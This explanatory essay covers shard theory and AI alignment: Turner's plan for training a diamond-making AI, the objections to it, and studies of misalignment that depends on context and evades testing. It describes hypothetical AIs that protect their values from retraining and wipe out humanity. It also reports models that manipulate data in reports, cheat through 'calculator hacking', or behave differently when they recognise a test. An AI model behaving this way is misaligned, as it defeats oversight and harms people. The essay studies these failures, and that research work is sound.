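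Udell's claim is most likely to hold if people's needs take few resources to satisfy. Suppose that 1 per cent of the resources would fully satisfy the human-compatible value, giving it a utility of 1. Providing them lowers the weighted sum by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and raises it by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so even an agent that maximises the sum will do it. Turner also expects shards to gain by specialising. One kind of comet might be better for making staples and another for diamonds, so a staple-shard and a diamond-shard could each take the kind that suits it. But with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and linear utilities, an agent that maximises the weighted sum gives the weaker value a comet only if the comet is more than nine times as useful to that value as to the stronger one.

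Under the weighted product, a value's share also depends on what it can withhold, because the product counts only gains over what each value would get without an agreement. The calculation above assumed that each would get nothing. If the first value could get 90 per cent of the resources anyway, only the other 10 per cent is open to bargaining, and the human-compatible value gets a tenth of that, or 1 per cent of the total.

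A proportional share can also go to situations where it doesn't help people. Garrabrant imagines someone who gives a weight of 2/3 to saving the world and 1/3 to playing video games, and who might be in any of five equally likely worlds. Their efforts to save the world are five times as effective in the fifth world as in the first. If the desire to play counts as one value across all five worlds, maximizing the weighted product means playing all the time in the two worlds where those efforts are least effective and never in the other three. Garrabrant thinks this exploits the desire to play, which is a desire to play in whichever world is real. If the desire to play in each world counts as a separate value, the person plays at least a fifth of the time in every world. An AI might similarly give human-compatible values their share only in situations where its other values have little to gain,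 leaving people in all other situations with nothing.

### Guiding plans and grading them

Turner explains his second reason for hope with the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard. She could make the child care about working hard, or about plans that she would judge to be hard work. A child who cares about her judgment has a reason to look for plans that she would overrate, so she would have to correctly judge every plan the child could think of. A child who cares about working hard has no such reason, and small differences in that child's values matter less. For example, one pupil may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, but both will probably do well at school.

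Turner makes the same point about a candy-shard made of thousands of subshards. If we removed the subshard that makes someone salivate on hearing the word "candy", the person would still value candy. He thinks an agent may be able to manage even a serious flaw if it knows which situations bring out the flaw and avoids them, like the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle.

But shards that guide planning also have to compare plans. In a rough program that Turner wrote for such an agent, the diamond-shard rates the predicted results of each change to a plan and accepts those that raise the rating. One reader argued that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that face an enormous search. On this view, the danger depends on how many plans the agent compares. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the shard's errors in rating them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of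 1. On average, the agent will overrate its favourite of three plans by 0.85, its favourite of a thousand by 3.2, and its favourite of a million by 4.9.

Turner answers that an agent that understands its own decision-making will predict this and avoid searches that are likely to fool it. That is plausible for errors by the agent's own standards, but it doesn't help with errors that only people would recognise. If training gives an AI a shard for smiling faces where its developers wanted one for happiness, a plan to paralyse people's faces into smiles is not an error by that shard's standard. Turner accepts that outcomes for people may depend on many details of how an AI's human-compatible shards work, and that getting these right might be very hard.

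### A plan for making diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner describes how developers might train an AI to make a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, so in his story it is acceptable for the AI to kill everyone. The AI also doesn't have to care only about diamonds. Turner thinks it would be extremely hard to produce an agent that maximises one familiar quantity.

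| Training | What it should instil |
|---|---|
| The network learns to predict a wide range of data, then to imitate people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds | A concept of diamonds and the ability to move around |
| Developers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects | A diamond-shard, and not a shard for gems or shiny things |
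| They penalise it for choosing two diamonds for certain, and reward it for choosing a 50 per cent chance of five | A tendency to choose more diamonds on average |
| They set harder and harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each | Intelligence, and a diamond-shard that is active in most situations |

The order matters because the AI learns to approach diamonds before it knows anything about training, so it can't pretend to care about them to protect some other value. Later, a diamond is present at every reward, so the diamond-shard gains more than any other shard. One reader pointed out that this relies heavily on early learning to constrain later learning, and suspected that the effect shrinks as networks grow.

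Eventually the AI learns to predict which of its shards will be active in a situation and how further training would change them. It then protects the diamond-shard, for example by restoring an earlier saved version of itself if its values drift. Finally, it settles on a utility function as a compromise among its shards, to avoid the kind of loss an agent suffers when it daydreams about dogs at work.

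The AI in the story also has shards for power, reward, games and human approval. The approval-shard is weak and is active mainly near people in settings like those of early training. The AI wipes out humanity before its shards reach their agreement, so the approval-shard doesn't save anyone. A desire for approval isn't the same as caring about people, and Turner wasn't trying to write a story in which they survive, but the story still shows how a weak shard connected with people could secure nothing. A stronger human-compatible shard could also be left out if it was inactive when the agent made the agreement, because the agreement includes only the shards active at that time.

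### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised the plan in October 2022. Turner answered him in the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*.

Soares first argued that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot. Tasks that required thought would make it intelligent, he said, but would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his chess games and mazes require thought and that he expects other shards to form alongside the diamond-shard.

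Soares also expected the AI to value things that resemble or accompany diamonds, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond. Turner asked why it would value these instead of diamonds rather than as well as them. He agreed that the diamond-shard might fail to form properly, but thought fairly simple changes to the training would probably prevent this.

Under a weighted sum, however, an AI that values other things as well as diamonds may make those things instead of diamonds. Suppose the AI gives a weight of 0.9 to each diamond and 0.1 to each glass bead, and that a tonne of material makes either one diamond or ten beads. The diamond is worth 0.9 and the ten beads are worth 1, so the AI makes only beads, even though diamonds have the larger weight. An AI maximizing the weighted product would still use nine-tenths of the material for diamonds.

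Soares's third objection was that nobody knows which shards would survive when the AI reflected on its values. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slight unease about it, but could still side with the unease after thinking it over. Turner replied that an agent that chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to would reject a utility function that led to none. He expected a shard to be at risk mainly when it conflicts directly with other powerful shards, though he called Soares's worry legitimate.

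Turner's reply is sound if the diamond-shard controls the AI's decisions while it reflects, but Soares doubted that it would. The shards might also misjudge what a utility function would lead to, as Dai feared. One commenter thought reflection would favour the few shards most closely tied to planning. A person plans around the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, and an AI might treat its safety-related shards the same way. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more context. Developers could have the AI think about its values during training and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. Without such training, the diamond-shard's influence over reflection depends on how far its training in mazes carries over.

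Finally, Soares said Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had asked how to build an AI that definitely maximises something simple, hoping the answer would show how to direct an AI's thinking in general. Turner said he had never claimed to solve that problem, and thought MIRI had been wrong to choose it.

### Shards that accept correction

Thomas Kwa considered a plan closer to what developers might want in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, which came out of a brainstorming session with Udell. Developers would first measure how reward affects behaviour in current systems. They would then use the results to give more powerful systems strong shards for corrigibility, which means letting people modify the system and perhaps helping them do it. Finally, they would make the systems far more intelligent and let their shards develop into stable values.

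Kwa described several ways the corrigibility-shards could lose influence. The observations that activate them might not occur in unfamiliar situations. If they didn't protect their goals from modification, other shards might overwrite those goals. Training might also limit their intelligence while other shards kept getting smarter.

Making the corrigibility-shards very strong also has a drawback. Suppose they can block any plan that would work against people. Kwa expects that as the AI's search becomes more powerful, a smaller and smaller proportion of its plans would pass. The AI might then be safe but not useful.

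Kwa also doubted that competition between shards explains how people form stable values. He attributed his own concern for animals partly to its high status in his culture and partly to noticing that animal suffering resembles human suffering. He had also gone vegan for a month and decided he trusted his moral intuitions more when he didn't associate animals with food. If an AI's values can change in ways like these, its developers can't predict the result just by measuring how strong its shards are.

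The usual approach to alignment is to specify the right objective and then get the AI to adopt it. Turner thinks this splits a hard problem into two extremely hard ones and objected when Kwa said that shard theory's problems might be no easier. Kwa then made the more cautious claim that it isn't clear they are substantially easier.

### What tests miss

If a shard's activation strength is close to zero in every test, developers learn almost nothing about its bids, however large they are. Suppose an AI behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations. Its developers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.03 per cent of conversations of that kind, but they can't conclude the same about kinds of context that weren't sampled.

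Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced models that fail this way. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

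In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3 per cent when the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations could also pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code. The researchers describe their experiments as small and artificial, but real training data is also likely to mix good and bad examples.

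*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training on well-behaved examples from one domain increased misbehaviour in a related one, in all four models and all three pairs of domains tested. Other behaviour mostly stayed the same, so a general test of alignment might not detect the problem.

An AI's role can also have a large effect on its behaviour. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares two scenarios in which models check whether experimental data meet statistical thresholds and write a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in only 4.5 per cent when preparing an application to renew a research grant. Two scenarios are too few to show which difference between them mattered, but a developer who had tested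 only the grant application would have badly underestimated how often the models misbehave when preparing a journal submission.

Being tested is itself a context, if a model can recognise it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses its title to name the difference between how a model behaves on a task when it recognises that it is being tested and how it behaves on the same task in conditions like ordinary use. Much smaller cues can matter too. The paper cites work by the UK AI Security Institute that found a 24-percentage-point gap in a measure of sycophancy between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways.

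OpenAI has tried to reduce the gap by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They compared its behaviour in these replies with its behaviour after release. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. Tests on prompts that had caused trouble before did so 54 per cent of the time.

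The simulation predicted exact rates less accurately. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. It also predicted that one kind of cheating, "calculator hacking", would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Better engineering could reduce those errors. But conversations with an earlier model can't include contexts that only a more capable one will encounter, such as an opportunity to take control of its own training. In Turner's story, the AI waits for such an opportunity before it acts against people.

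### Learning what people value

Having an AI work out people's utility function and maximise it may not avoid these problems, because people's choices vary with context too. Suppose a man would give up £60 for an extra hour with his family when he is at home, but only £15 when he is at work. If an AI averages its observations to fit a single rate, that rate will depend on where it observed him. It will get £24 if 80 per cent of the observations come from work, and £51 if 80 per cent come from home.

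Observing someone more won't settle which context reflects what they really value. Soares gives the example of people who couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but could drop a nuclear bomb. They might make their values consistent by caring about distant people as much as those in front of them, or by caring as little about both as they now do about distant people. Their past choices don't determine which they would accept.

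The AI could ask people to reflect on their values, but their answers may depend on when it asks and what they have just been thinking about. Turner doubts that anything in his own brain computes a true version of his values that an AI could maximise.

An AI could instead learn both of the man's rates and use one when he is at home and the other when he is at work. That would be enough for many small decisions. But suppose he asks whether to take a job that pays £30 for each hour it takes away from his family. He should accept it by his rate at work but refuse it by his rate at home.
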